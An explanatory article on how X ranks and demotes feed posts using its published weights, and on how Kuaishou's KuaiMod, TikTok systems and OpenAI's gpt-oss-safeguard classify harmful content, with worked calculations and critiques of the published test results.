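Facebook and YouTube keep their demotion formulas secret. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, including how much a post's score falls when the ranking model predicts that the viewer will report it. Anyone can therefore calculate X's penalties using the published numbers. X has published much less about the classifiers and cutoffs that decide which posts are too harmful to show.

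### What X released and when

Twitter first published ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that key parameters, the trained models and the data were missing. An explanatory file did list some ranking weights, but the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the company soon changed it.

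In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of a new ranking system and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released the code on 20 January in a repository named xai-org/x-algorithm, after Musk's AI company xAI. Major updates followed on 15 May and 13 August.

The May version gave the formula without the weights, and the August version added them. A TechCrunch story, excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, reported that the release included the parameters X uses to weight different signals. Two outside readings of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), give weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The second, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, has the fuller table.

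### From a few thousand posts to 35

X's guide to the repository, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes the feed's steps in order as of May. When a user opens the feed, X gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and uses a two-tower model, like the one on Instagram Explore, to find posts from other accounts. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. These filters mostly enforce the user's choices. According to Foreground Digital's reading of the August code, X also runs an early spam and abuse check on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

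The remaining posts go to Phoenix, a ranking model that X adapted from xAI's language model Grok. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. It uses the user's past likes, replies and other actions to predict the probability of each action the user might take on a post. X's guide lists 15 such actions, and *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (2026) counts 19 signals in the May release. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including continuous ones such as viewing time.

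X combines these predictions in a weighted sum, as Explore does, with negative weights for reporting a post, blocking or muting its author and tapping "not interested". It then adjusts the score, for example multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reducing it for repeated posts from one author.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X starts with a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares to replace posts removed by the main safety check, which runs after the selection and covers spam, violence and gore.

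People at X still set a good deal of the ranking system by hand, including the weights, the 0.75 multiplier and the filters, while user behaviour determines the probabilities. X claims in its guide to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which may be true of what goes into Phoenix. The safety check is partly learned and partly set by hand, since a model estimates whether a post is, say, spam, and a rule determines what happens at a given score.

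Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a cap on the total harm in a feed would have to be applied after scoring. X already has a later step that considers roughly the top 150 posts together and weighs their scores against their similarity, to avoid filling the feed with near-identical posts. A harm cap could probably go there too, but neither X's guide nor *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes one.

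### How likely must a report be to cancel a reply?

Suppose Phoenix gives a post a 5% chance of a reply from a particular viewer. With a weight of 5, this adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the score, as much as a 50% chance of a like. To cancel it, the predicted chance of a report must be

0.25 / 234 = 0.00107

or about 0.11%. The table gives the same calculation for each negative action, using the August weights.

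| Predicted action | Weight | Chance that cancels a 5% chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Report the post | −234 | 0.11%, or 1 in 936 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.43%, or 1 in 235 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.58%, or 1 in 173 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.80%, or 1 in 125 |

In practice, a post disappears from view well before its score falls to zero, because thousands of others are competing for 50 places. If the score goes negative, X converts it to a value in a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a non-negative score. The post stays in the ranking, but it would appear only if there were almost nothing else to show.

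According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. Reports, for example, are so rare that a small weight would have no visible effect. The table therefore does not show that X considers a mute worse than a block.

If a viewer and a poster follow each other, X raises the reply weight for the poster's original posts from 5 to 20. A 5% chance of a reply then adds 1.0 to the post's score, and a 0.43% chance of a report cancels it. For the same chance of a reply, that is four times the chance of a report needed to cancel the gain at a weight of 5.

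The 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, and roughly −369 for a report, according to *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*. With those weights, a 0.18% chance of a report cancelled out a 5% chance of a reply. Reports therefore count for more relative to replies now than they did in 2023, even though the report weight is now smaller.

Putting such a large weight on a rare event makes the ranking sensitive to small prediction errors. If Phoenix predicts a 0.05% chance of a report, the post loses 0.12 and keeps about half of what the likely reply added. At 0.15%, it loses 0.35 and its score falls below zero. The model has to distinguish one report in 2,000 viewings from one in 667, and for most users it has few past reports to learn from.

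*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of other people's actions. People misread them after the August release when they divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. A thousand coordinated reports don't subtract anything directly from a post's score in this formula, though they could still hurt the post if X uses them to train Phoenix or to trigger a safety review.

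### A penalty that depends on who is reading

Because the predictions are specific to each viewer, the same post can score very differently for different people. For example, three viewers might see a post that insults an ethnic minority. Their probabilities of liking, replying to or reporting it are invented here, and the score is simplified to count only those three actions.

| Viewer | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
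|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the post | 10% | 5% | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Objects and tends to argue | 0% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.38 |
| Objects and tends to report | 0% | 5% | 0.3% | −0.45 |

For a viewer who agrees with the post, the chance of a report lowers the post's score by only 0.002 points. Like Explore's "see less" weight, the negative weight reflects only how likely this viewer is to object. The post can still spread among people who enjoy it, while the people it insults may never see it.

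An insulting post scores highest for viewers who are likely to argue with it, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The formula treats someone who would rather answer an insult than report it as an interested reader. X could correct for this by subtracting a harm score that is the same for every viewer, but none of the 20 weights in Foreground Digital's table applies to such a score.

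The best-known audit of the feed suggests this is a real problem. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each user's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each post, such as whether its author was angry and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

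Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards a political out-group appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. Ranking the posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, though it may also have strengthened echo chambers.

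The audit took place a month before the first code release and almost three years before X introduced the present system, so its percentages don't describe today's feed. But Twitter was probably already using something close to the 2023 weights, which heavily penalized posts that users were predicted to report. If so, the penalty did not stop the feed from amplifying hostile posts, though the amplification might have been worse without the penalty. The audit could not test that.

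Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study with broadly similar findings, in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared their For You feeds with their feeds of followed accounts. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, attributed this partly to the ranking formula, which does not treat all types of engagement equally. Some or all of these feeds may also predate the 2026 system.

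### What the safety filters do

If negative weights don't hold back a harmful post that its audience likes, the safety filters have to. X's filter can allow a post, cover it with a warning the viewer can tap through, or drop it. The rules depend on whether the viewer follows the author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following someone switches off 26 checks.

X filters strangers' posts more strictly because some of its spam classifiers aim for high recall, and their false alarms do less damage there than on posts from someone the viewer chose to follow. But people who follow a hateful account are also the least likely to report it, so wherever those 26 checks would have caught its posts, the filter and the negative weights are both weak for its followers. The stricter rules can still make it harder for those posts to reach anyone else.

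One safety system in the August code, which looks for coordinated spam in replies, shows how X turns a classifier's output into a demotion. Clayton Bax, who writes as Onyx Digital Intelligence, traced it in *Excluded to reduce gameability*. A language model flags replies in a thread that seem to be spam. Hand-written checks then discard the result if the newest reply is not among the flagged replies, if the thread's original author has already replied to that account, or if the model flagged only one post. Otherwise, X sets the ranking score of the flagged replies to zero and attaches a safety label to them. The checks should raise precision, but they can cause the system to miss a spammer who works alone.

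X doesn't run this detector on threads whose original author has fewer than 1,000 followers, which makes sense if computing power is scarce, since few people see those threads. It also skips replies from government accounts and from accounts with a high internal reputation score.

Alongside the August release, X introduced a page called Under the Hood, where eligible users can download a record of the labels on their account and posts. This partly answers the complaint about hidden demotion, but the record may miss some cases. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, Bax found that in some threads involving accounts with more than 15,000 followers, X can set a reply's score to zero without labelling it if its author is a government body or has a high reputation score. The reply's author would then see no label despite the demotion. Bax had not seen the page's output, and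 only X knows how often this happens.

### What published code lets outsiders check

X has withheld the parts that would show how its safety systems judge a post. In the August code, it left out the prompts for the language models that classify posts, "to reduce gameability" according to a comment in the code. It also left out some rule files and replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99, evidently a placeholder. Without the cutoffs, outsiders can't work out how violent a post must be before X drops it, or estimate the filter's precision and recall.

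X has also not released the full-size Phoenix model. It released a small version with two layers, about three gigabytes, which anyone can run to learn how the system works. But the small model's estimate of the chance of a report may differ considerably from the full-size model's. Outsiders who calculate how a 0.1% chance of a report affects a post still cannot find out which posts get that prediction.

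An academic audit of X's older code found a similar pattern. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined about 615,000 lines of code in the 2025 version of the repository that X first published in 2023. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they reached something X had not released. They found 13 of these missing pieces, including models, services, lists of labels and configuration values. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X's use of Grok to classify and annotate posts made inspection harder.

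Their method also shows why reading the published code is not enough to know how the running system works. The 2025 release still contained code from 2023 that the system no longer used, along with 36 references to parameters that could have been mistaken for more unused code. Some values in the code were defaults that X could override on its own servers, such as the 0.75 multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. That multiplier appears again in the August 2026 release.

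Bax cautions that nobody outside X can confirm that X runs the published code, and Slashdot readers raised the same objection as soon as the story appeared. Researchers had already told Engadget that the January release was of little use for understanding how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release answers some of this criticism because it makes the weights public, but it doesn't let anyone verify that X uses them.

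Still, published code reveals rules that are hard to find by testing from outside. A researcher would need a great many test accounts to discover that a spam detector ignores threads started by people with fewer than 1,000 followers, or that following an author turns off 26 checks. In the code these rules are a few lines long, and once they are public, people can argue about whether they are fair.

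The code and weights alone cannot show how X's feed affects users, because that also depends on who posts, who reads and what they do next. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026 and summarised by Nature Asia, users assigned to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their policy priorities, while switching from that feed to a chronological one had little effect on views.

As with Facebook's demotions, the fear that people will game the system is a fair reason to hide the prompts, but not the totals. The release already reveals that the coordinated-spam detector ignores small accounts' threads, which is arguably more useful to spammers than the prompts would be. The reply-spam code counts its detections and how often it skips a label because the author is exempt. X could publish those counts, along with the share of views that go to posts its filters later remove.

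## Kuaishou: a vision-language model that removes videos from recommendation

X classifies posts with language models but keeps their prompts secret. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users, has published much more about how it trains a similar model. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, a vision-language model (a language model that takes images as well as text). KuaiMod labels a video as harmless or as a particular type of violation, and Kuaishou stops recommending the videos it flags.

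The researchers, most of whom work at Kuaishou, compare their approach to common law. Human moderators usually work like judges in a civil-law system, who apply a written code. KuaiMod learns from past cases instead, because a detailed code takes too long to revise when trends change quickly. (Other moderation models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, read the written rules each time they classify something.)

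### Where the cases come from

KuaiMod started with 15 types of violation in four groups: law and public safety, content ethics, prohibited commerce, and intellectual property. When moderators found a violation that fitted none of the types, a larger model with 20 billion parameters proposed a new label, and people reviewed each label before adding it. The list now has more than 100 labels.

Kuaishou finds likely violations through its users' reactions. It takes the day's most reported videos, each with more than 30 reports, and the most disliked ones, each with a dislike rate above 50%. It also takes videos with over 2,000 plays and more than 80% negative comments. It takes harmless examples from a queue of videos that staff have judged to be high quality, that nobody has reported, and that have a dislike rate below 0.1%.

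For the first training set, Kuaishou sampled 50,000 videos from six months of these lists, and moderators labelled which ones broke the rules. Users' reactions therefore determined only which videos the moderators saw.

### Five steps to a verdict

Kuaishou wanted the model to learn how to reach a label as well as which label to give. It showed the larger model each video together with the correct label and asked it to explain why the label fitted. The larger model then rewrote its explanation as a review in five steps:

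1. Describe what the video frames show.
2. Look for explicit violations in that description, the title, the on-screen text and the transcript of the speech.
3. Decide whether this is enough to assign a label.
4. If it isn't, use viewers' comments to judge how the video affects people.
5. Summarise the findings, assign a label and give the main reasons.

The larger model checked these reviews, and people corrected the faulty ones. Because the larger model already had the label when it wrote them, some reviews may justify the label plausibly without showing a good way to reach it. KuaiMod learns to write its review before its label, which makes it more accurate, but the reasons it gives for flagging a video may not be what determined the label.

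Using a transcript in step 2 also loses information. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from TikTok, points out that transcripts leave out tone of voice and non-speech sounds, so a model can miss violations that are obvious to anyone listening. It can also wrongly flag risky words that are clearly innocent in the original video.

### Two rounds of training

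The version of KuaiMod that Kuaishou runs has 7 billion parameters. In the first round, supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the five-step reviews one word at a time (strictly, one token, which can be part of a word). Write x for the video's frames, text and comments, and y₁ to y_N for the words of the review. Training minimises

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gives to the next word of the review. A word to which it gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The model therefore learns most from the words it found least likely. But the label is only a few words of a long review, so a model can achieve a low loss and still often choose the wrong label.

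The second round, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains KuaiMod on its own mistakes. Kuaishou runs the fine-tuned model several times on each training video and pairs a review that reaches the right label, y_r, with one that reaches a wrong label, y_w. Reviews that people corrected earlier provide further pairs. For each pair, training minimises

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x)) − log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x))])

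Here π is the probability of a review under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from the end of the first round. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracketed term is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the right review twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely, the bracketed term becomes log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 1 the loss drops to 0.22.

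### Daily updates from user feedback

Once KuaiMod is running, Kuaishou looks every day for videos on which the model and users seem to disagree. It provisionally labels videos that users report, dislike or comment on negatively as harmful, and high-quality videos and the day's most popular videos as harmless. Human reviewers then examine only the videos where KuaiMod's label differs from the provisional one.

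| | KuaiMod flags the video | KuaiMod passes the video |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, disliked or negatively commented | No review | Human review |
| Popular or high-quality | Human review | No review |

If the reviewers find that KuaiMod was wrong, its review and a corrected one form a new pair for DPO. If KuaiMod was right and the users were merely annoyed, the larger model writes a review explaining what might have upset them and why the video doesn't break the rules. Each update needs only a few hundred examples, so daily training takes little compute.

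Lu and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from user feedback and describe a lower report rate as the reward, but the report rate doesn't appear in the DPO formula. Reports help select which videos people review, and the model learns from the reviewers' labels. This is safer than rewarding the model directly for fewer reports, which could teach it to remove anything that some group of users dislikes.

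### The offline test

Kuaishou tested KuaiMod on 1,000 videos, 422 of them harmful. The published rates imply that it caught 357 of these and wrongly flagged 11 of the 578 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 92.4%, a precision of 97% and a recall of 85%. The table compares its accuracy at distinguishing harmful from harmless videos with that of the main alternatives.

| Model | Trained on Kuaishou's data? | Accuracy |
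|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, Google's text classifier | No | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI | No | 76.2% |
| CN-CLIP, a small image and text model | Yes | 78.5% |
| Intern-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters | Yes, on labels alone | 82.3% |
| KuaiMod | Yes | 92.4% |

Intern-VL reached 89.8% after KuaiMod's full training, so most of KuaiMod's lead over it came from the training method. Leaving out either the five-step format or DPO lowered KuaiMod's accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. Without any of this training, Kuaishou's base model scored 52.7%, worse than calling every video harmless.

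The same researchers built the model and the test, and they probably made the test easier than real moderation. The harmless videos had no reports and hardly any dislikes, while the harmful ones had provoked strong reactions. The researchers also kept only videos on which the annotators agreed, which excluded most of the disputed cases, the hardest ones to moderate. KuaiMod can also read viewers' comments, some of which had helped to select the harmful videos.

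The comparison with GPT-4o is also not quite fair, because the prompt for the result in the table asked whether a video was "violative" without giving Kuaishou's rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about newer general models. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, criticises the test because it contains only Chinese content and masks people's faces. The ByteDance researchers were promoting their own test, but both limitations could affect the results.

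KuaiMod wrongly flagged 1.9% of the harmless videos. At that rate, its precision would drop from 97% to about 4% if 0.1% of uploads were harmful, as in the earlier example.

### Removing flagged videos from promotion

Kuaishou's first use of KuaiMod is as a hard filter that applies only to videos users have reported more than five times. If KuaiMod judges one of these videos to be a violation, Kuaishou stops promoting it. Limiting the filter to heavily reported videos makes it much more precise because a larger share of them are harmful. If 20% were harmful, the error rates from the test would give a precision of about 92%. The real figure may be lower, since harmless videos that many people report are probably harder to classify than the ones in the test.

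The restriction also saves computing power. Kuaishou's cluster of 48 graphics cards can process 6.81 videos per second, or about 590,000 a day. That roughly matches the 600,000 or so candidate videos Kuaishou reports moderating each day, whereas platforms of this kind receive millions of new videos daily.

Kuaishou ran A/B tests of the filter on two services. On Nebula, a lightweight app for short videos, the report rate fell by 24.3%, while daily users rose by 0.016% and total app time fell by 0.002%. On Featured, which shows relatively high-quality videos, the report rate fell by 19.0%, while daily users fell by 0.002% and total app time rose by 0.012%. Lu and colleagues do not say how long the tests lasted, how many users took part or how large the margins of error were. On a service with 10 million daily users, 0.016% is 1,600 people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

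Any loss of engagement therefore seems to have been very small, unlike the loss Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when they hid toxic posts. One likely reason is that Kuaishou removed only videos that many viewers had already objected to. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In Kuaishou data from April and May 2022, users watched about the same proportion of the videos they flagged as of other videos, so replacing a flagged video with a typical one might make little difference to viewing time. However, the study counted taps on "Do not recommend" together with reports, and it covered only people who had used at least one of these buttons.

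The fall in reports is harder to interpret, because Kuaishou chose which videos to check by their reports and then measured success by counting reports. Removing almost any of these videos would have improved the result. A third group, in which Kuaishou removed every video with more than five reports, would have shown what KuaiMod added. That group would probably have had even fewer reports but also lost many harmless videos. To find out whether users saw less harmful content, Kuaishou would also have needed moderators to label a random sample of views.

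### Giving the verdicts to the ranking model

On its main site, Kuaishou still strictly filtered illegal and severely harmful videos, but it allowed some milder violations to remain in recommendations and gave KuaiMod's verdicts on them to the ranking model as extra information. In an A/B test, daily users rose by 0.028%, average app time by 0.033% and total app time by 0.063%. For someone who spends two hours a day in the app, a rise of 0.033% is a little over two seconds a day.

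Lu and colleagues call this personalised moderation, and give the example of a video that is suitable for adults but may be unsuitable for minors. But the labels only give the ranking model extra information; they don't penalise a video. If the model learns that a user watches vulgar videos to the end, a "vulgar" label helps it find more of them, and the same label can help it avoid them for someone who skips them. The result shows that the labels help to predict or increase engagement, which is useful to Kuaishou. It doesn't show whether users saw more or less harmful content, and the researchers published no report rate for this test.

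### What user reports can stand for

Reports are useful because they come from people who have watched the video, and they can reveal a new kind of violation before anyone writes a rule about it. But they are rare. In the data that De Toni and colleagues studied, about 71% of users flagged nothing in a month. Of the rest, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000 videos they watched.

A filter that waits for more than five reports is therefore slow. If one viewer in 1,000 reports a harmful video, six reports take about 6,000 views. KuaiMod can then protect later viewers, but not the first 6,000. For the same reason, comments can't help with a newly posted video.

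The bigger problem, as with X's negative weights, is harmful content that its viewers like. A video that glorifies starvation might never get enough reports for KuaiMod to check it. The daily updates could still catch it if it became popular and KuaiMod flagged it, because a human reviewer would then see the mismatch. But if KuaiMod also missed it, there would be no mismatch, and no reviewer would see the video (the bottom right cell of the table).

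Organised reporting could cause the opposite error. Suppose a group reports a harmless video by someone it dislikes. If KuaiMod passes the video, the conflict between its verdict and the reports can send the case to a human reviewer. This safeguard can fail if the group also fills the comments with accusations, because KuaiMod uses comments when its verdict is uncertain. If the accusations lead it to flag the video, its verdict matches the reports and no reviewer sees the case. Lu and colleagues do not report testing KuaiMod against such a campaign.

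Kuaishou could reduce both problems by sending reviewers a random sample of the videos on which users and the model agree. It could also survey people who never report anything. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from questionnaires, and reports higher satisfaction and watch time in a seven-day A/B test on a short-video platform. But satisfaction questionnaires can miss dangerous videos that viewers are satisfied with.

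### Later systems at TikTok, ByteDance and Kuaishou

TikTok has published a better-documented A/B test, though it concerned copied videos rather than harmful ones. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MatchLM2Lite*, trained a large model to recognise copies from images, sound and text, then trained a small one, MatchLite, to imitate it with about a thirty-fifth of the computation. When someone posts a video, TikTok finds the most visually similar one already on the platform, and MatchLite scores how likely the new one is to be a copy. TikTok demotes videos with high scores.

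The test lasted two weeks and covered 10% of the platform's video traffic. The share of views going to copied videos fell by 2.5%, with no significant change in the time users spent on the platform. This result isn't comparable with Kuaishou's much larger fall in reports. TikTok's control group already had an older model that recognised copies from images alone, so the 2.5% measures only the improvement over that model. TikTok also counted views of the content it wanted to limit, which is a more direct measure than reports. Demoting copies should also have little effect on engagement, because the original is often just as entertaining.

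Other TikTok systems look for suspicious videos without waiting for reports. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares each new video with a collection of known violations and sends only the most similar 2.5% to a large model. In an A/B test on 12 types of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. The researchers give no figures for harmful views or engagement. This approach can catch a violation before anyone watches it, but it may miss one that looks unlike anything in the collection.

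Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Fall Short*, built a system that groups suspicious TikTok videos to find new kinds of violation, then drafts rules for people to review. The system cut the average time between discovering a problem and updating the rules from 25.8 days to 7.7. In an online test, a moderation model trained on the updated rules reduced new types of clickbait from 0.0047% to 0.0040% of views. The old model started running 12 days before the new one, so changes in what people posted could explain part of the difference.

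At ByteDance, Yang and colleagues apply the common-law idea more literally. For each new video, one of their models retrieves the three most similar cases from about 100,000 past violations and uses them to decide whether the video is a violation. Moderators can therefore add a precedent without retraining the model. In simulations, the whole system reduced the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%, and reduced wrongful flags. But it examines only a sample of frames, so someone could hide a violation in a frame it skips. KuaiMod also uses selected frames, so it probably has the same weakness.

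Kuaishou has since trained a model for adverts, described in *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Kuaishou rewards this model for identifying the right violation under its written policy and for reasoning that a second model judges sound, rather than using reports as the reward. Leaving out reports makes sense for misleading adverts, since people who believe a false claim have no reason to report it. The published results come from offline tests.

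## gpt-oss-safeguard: a moderation model that reads the written rules

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025. They are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. A platform gives the models its written policy together with each post, and it can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the models. KuaiMod learns Kuaishou's rules from past cases, so teaching it a new rule takes new cases and more training.

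### Inputs, reasoning and verdict

Most moderation models have fixed categories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. The classifier never receives the policy. If a platform later decides to allow news reports about self-harm, it has to relabel examples and train the classifier again.

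gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy as its system message, the part of a prompt that holds a language model's standing instructions, and the post as the user's message. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict in the format the platform has specified. This can be a single 0 or 1, the number of the violated rule, or a verdict with a short explanation. Both models read only text.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says policies work best when they are short, ideally 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 words), including definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally", which make it unclear when a rule applies.

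None of these outputs is a probability. A hard filter can use a 0 or 1 directly, but a penalty of the form u − λh needs a graded harm score h. A platform could assign 0.3 to mild violations and 0.9 to severe ones, but it would be choosing those numbers, not estimating how likely the post is to be harmful.

OpenAI has not fully published how it trained gpt-oss-safeguard. It started with its open general-purpose models, gpt-oss, and followed an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its label for a piece of content matched the one human experts judged correct. OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning.

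### One clause and three posts

Suppose a platform writes this policy:

- Return 1 if the post violates a rule and 0 if it does not.
- Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself.
- Rule 1: Posts must not encourage self-harm.
- Rule 2: Posts must not name a method of self-harm.
- Rule 3: Recovery stories and news reports are exempt from rule 2.

The table shows how a careful reader would judge three posts under three versions of rule 3. In the recovery story, a woman writes that she has not hurt herself for a year and describes in some detail what she used to do. The news report covers an inquest and names the method in one sentence. In the encouragement, someone tells readers that hurting themselves will make them feel better.

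| Rule 3 | Recovery story | News report | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recovery stories and news reports are exempt from rule 2." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "News reports are exempt from rule 2." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Recovery stories and news reports that give no details are exempt from rule 2." | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |

The encouragement violates rule 1 in every version. Deleting two words and a conjunction from rule 3 is enough to forbid the recovery story.

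In the third version, the verdict on the recovery story depends on whether "that give no details" applies to both kinds of post or only to news reports. A human moderator might ask a colleague which is meant, but the model has to pick one reading, and a trivial rewording could change which one it picks.

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced ready-made policies that platforms can use as a starting point for moderating content shown to teenagers. One policy allows someone to ask why a viral challenge is dangerous but forbids calling a choking challenge hilarious.

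### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the gpt-oss-safeguard models with Safety Reasoner, the much larger gpt-5-thinking, and the gpt-oss models they are based on. ToxicChat is a public set of user queries to a chatbot. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
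|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

In the first test, each model judged a text under several policies at once and got credit only if it was right on all of them. A model that scored 46% may therefore still be fairly accurate on single policies. For example, a model that was right 95% of the time on each of 15 policies would also score 46% if its errors were independent. OpenAI does not give the number of policies.

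Fine-tuning added 11 to 14 percentage points on the test that used OpenAI's own policies and labels, but only 2.5 to 4 on the public tests. OpenAI's policies and labels may resemble the training material, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to what another platform would get.

The table doesn't include a small classifier trained for a single task, which many platforms already use. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures. It still builds such classifiers itself, and in November it published details of one that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026). gpt-oss-safeguard could not have done that job because it can't read images, and an editable policy would add little anyway because the category rarely changes.

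### Exceptions and long policies

Handling exceptions like rule 3 is a serious weakness. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with a policy, and asked them to list every violated rule. The scores below are averages that include partial credit for nearly correct lists.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions |
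|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% |

In the one-rule method, the researchers placed the relevant exceptions next to each rule. gpt-oss-safeguard then did nearly as well as GPT-5.5, a much more expensive general model. It can evidently apply an exception but has trouble finding the relevant ones in a policy of almost 30 rules. Asking about each rule separately avoids the problem but takes almost 30 runs per conversation.

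These policies were well above the length OpenAI recommends, so the test was hard for its model. But real policies are longer still. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. A platform could split its policy by category, but OpenAI found that putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy slightly, and running them separately costs more.

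When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to bare category descriptions, general models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. The added detail mostly prevented false alarms, so a platform that cuts its policy to 600 tokens may see more of them.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

A moderator can read the model's reasoning to see which rule it applied, and use it to answer an author who appeals. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy. As with KuaiMod, the stated reasons may not be what determined the verdict.

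One way to check whether a model uses the written rules is to delete the violated rule and see whether the verdict changes. *LPG* (2026) reports this test on three models other than gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow custom policies, switched in only 36%, so in most cases it still judged the text unsafe without the rule.

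Changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%, but some of its verdicts changed. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before giving a verdict, which may help, but a platform should run both checks on its own policy before trusting the explanations.

Verdicts can also differ between runs on the same post and rules. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so two runs may follow different reasoning to different answers. OpenAI's report does not give a rate for these disagreements. Majumdar and colleagues turned the randomness off, which makes verdicts repeatable but no more correct. Another option is to take a majority vote over several runs. If the model flags a borderline post in 70% of runs, a vote of three flags it 78% of the time but takes three times the compute. The share of runs that flag a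 post could also serve as a rough harm score.

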